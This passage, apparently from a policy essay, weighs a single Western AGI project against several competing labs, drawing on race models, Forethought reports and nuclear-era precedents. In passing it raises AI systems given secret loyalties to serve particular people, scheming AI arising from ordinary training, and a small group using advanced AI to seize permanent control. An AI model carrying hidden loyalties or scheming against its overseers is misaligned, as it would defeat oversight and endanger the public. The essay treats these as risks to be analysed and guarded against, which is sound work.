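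The obvious precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nuclear technology under government ownership, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. But the government had paid for most of that technology from the start, whereas private investors own the leading AI labs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The White House Accord of September 2026 instead leaves the companies separate and largely self-policing.

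Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some merit in a milder version, in which the government adds a cautious public developer without closing any private ones. UChicago Harris reports that private competitors might respond by becoming more careful, and that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a fully open language model that was far less capable than the leading models. A project with no chance of winning gives the leaders little reason to change their pace. A public project strong enough to influence them would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, and it would join the race if a later government told it to win.

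An international project would need the consent of several governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how they might develop AGI together, though its authors don't plan to take most of the work further. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought also discusses Intelsat as a model, which would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to what they invested, so the United States began with more than half the votes and had good reason to take part.

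The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a less encouraging precedent. The United States proposed that an international authority own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and offered to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. An AGI project that included China would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first. One that left China out would be a larger Western project, with most of the same effects on the race between the United States and China.

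### Publishing every finding at once

Gan's other remedy, which needs no merger, is to require every lab to publish its capability findings as soon as it makes them. All the labs would then work from one shared frontier, and a lab that discovered something useful would help its rivals as much as itself.

Under this rule, a lab's research speeds up every lab equally, so hurrying no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. The lab also bears the full danger of the faster progress it causes, instead of a third. Its reasons for choosing a pace are then the same as those for setting a common rule. The chance of catastrophe falls to 6%, about half of what it would be if the contest ended but research stayed private.

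This may seem backwards, since scientists usually publish to speed up research. Gan's model leaves out that benefit: in it, three labs sharing their work advance no faster than one of them would alone. If their discoveries added up instead, each lab would still have the same reason to hold back, and would contribute less. But labs that kept up their research for some other reason, such as not believing in the danger, would reach the end of the takeoff period sooner.

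Even short delays in sharing would bring back part of the contest. If a lab used its findings privately for three months, and that put it three months ahead of two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to about 39%. A lab might also publish its minor results and hide the important ones, which inspectors would find harder to check than the number of chips because the ideas may not be written down.

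The most serious difficulty with publishing findings is that people abroad could read them. In Gan's separate model of two countries, better security gives the leader more time to slow down, and publishing everything would give it less. If publication were limited to American labs, thousands of employees at rival companies would have to keep the findings secret, and the findings would be only as secure as they were at the least secure company. Gan leaves foreign access out of the publication result and presents immediate publication as a benchmark.

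A lab that adopted the policy alone would hand its discoveries to rivals that kept theirs private. The field was nonetheless fairly open for a while. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Voluntary openness ended roughly when the findings became valuable, which is also when sharing them would have started to affect the race.

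Publishing only safety findings would give foreign rivals much less help, but it wouldn't remove the contest.

### What a single project would put at risk

Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would concentrate, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The project would have no comparable competitor and no commercial need to sell its best models to anyone. It would also work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could. The small group running it might use AI far more capable than anything available to the public. In the worst case, they might use it to seize permanent control of the country.

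One way to do that would be to give the AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to serve particular people. Rival labs employ experts who could detect such tampering and would gain by exposing it. If there is only one project, most of those experts work for it.

The government could try to limit the project's power, for example by letting it train and test the basic models but requiring it to share them with many companies that adapt and sell them. Forethought objects that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company with rivals can lose business if it overcharges customers or hides its best model, but a monopoly keeps to its rules only while someone enforces them. An international project doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project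 to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

Relying on a single project also carries the risk that every powerful model may share a flaw in its method of controlling AI, with no competing lab testing a different method. Polborn recalls an early hydrogen bomb test that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had treated one form of lithium as almost inert. The United States had already opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to give Los Alamos competition, and the two later reviewed each other's designs. A single AI project could likewise include rival teams, although Forethought warns that they may race each other too.

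The effect on model theft is less clear. A single project has fewer security systems to defend and can call on the government's best protection. It is also a more valuable target, so a foreign state might attack it earlier and with more effort. If the project grew larger than all the labs it replaced combined, spies could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. Forethought expects fewer groups would manage to steal the models, but doubts consolidation would do much to stop China, which has the most skill and would have the strongest motive.

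China might also respond by merging its own labs. Forethought considers whether pooling American compute would lengthen the US lead and let the project slow down later, when caution is most valuable. More bureaucracy and less innovation could cancel out the gain, and China might try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Politics could also prevent the pause, because leaders who created the project to beat China would find it hard to explain why it should stop.

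The Manhattan Project had no domestic rival, but fear of Germany still drove it. Polborn describes how Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, heard that an atomic explosion might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. Compton first thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He later said he would go ahead if the chance was no more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had used the right model.

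Forethought's 2024 case against consolidation also assumed that governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing between Western labs, and that competition over safety would offset some of the rest. Two years later, no law limits how fast a lab may develop AI, and labs have been quicker to copy one another's safety documents than one another's restraint. Having several competing projects now looks more dangerous than Forethought assumed, which strengthens the case for merging them but doesn't reduce the danger of concentrated power.

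Some people support a single project because they think the industry will end up with one anyway, so the government should design it well while it can. The appendix to *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that this outcome is not inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. Five American companies remain near the frontier despite these costs.

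The appendix also proposes ways to stop a leader from getting too far ahead. One would require a lab to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, where effective compute counts both chips and better methods. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the rule would keep rivals at most about 13 months behind. Rivals would lose less by coming second, so the rule might reduce the pressure to race as well as limit the leader's power.

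### One bad project or one good one

A reader who replied to the note compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are AI systems that don't do what people intend. If a single such system can cause a catastrophe, every extra project adds risk even if nobody is racing. If each project has a 10% chance of producing one, eight independent projects have a 57% chance of producing at least one.

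One of the note's defenders answered that a single good project might save the rest. A lab that learned to control advanced AI could share the method, use its own AI to check other systems, or prove that safe development was commercially possible. Strong evidence that ordinary training produces scheming AI would also make every lab more careful, and five labs are more likely than one to find it.

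Suppose each of five projects independently has a 40% chance of producing safe AGI. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, all five must succeed for the world to be safe, and the chance of that is 1%. If one success is enough to protect everyone, the chance of safety is 92%. With a single project, the chance is 40% in both cases. The right number of projects therefore depends almost entirely on whether a safe AI can stop a dangerous one of similar strength.

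The reader who proposed the urn thinks it usually can't, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. They also doubt that labs would share a valuable discovery with competitors, and have seen no race to the top on safety. The defender thinks one good project would count for more now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

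Both calculations exaggerate the difference, because real projects aren't independent. Labs hire from one another and train their models in similar ways, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. The more alike they are, the closer both results come to the 40% for a single project, and the less having several labs protects against a shared mistake.

The reader and the note also differ on what counts as a single project. The reader would include regulation strict enough to decide who may train which models, while the note includes only one organisation that does all the pretraining. Under the note's definition, a regulator could control how many risky draws the industry makes without creating a single project, and several labs could still check one another's work. This would keep the technology from being held by one organisation, although the regulator would have a good deal of power.
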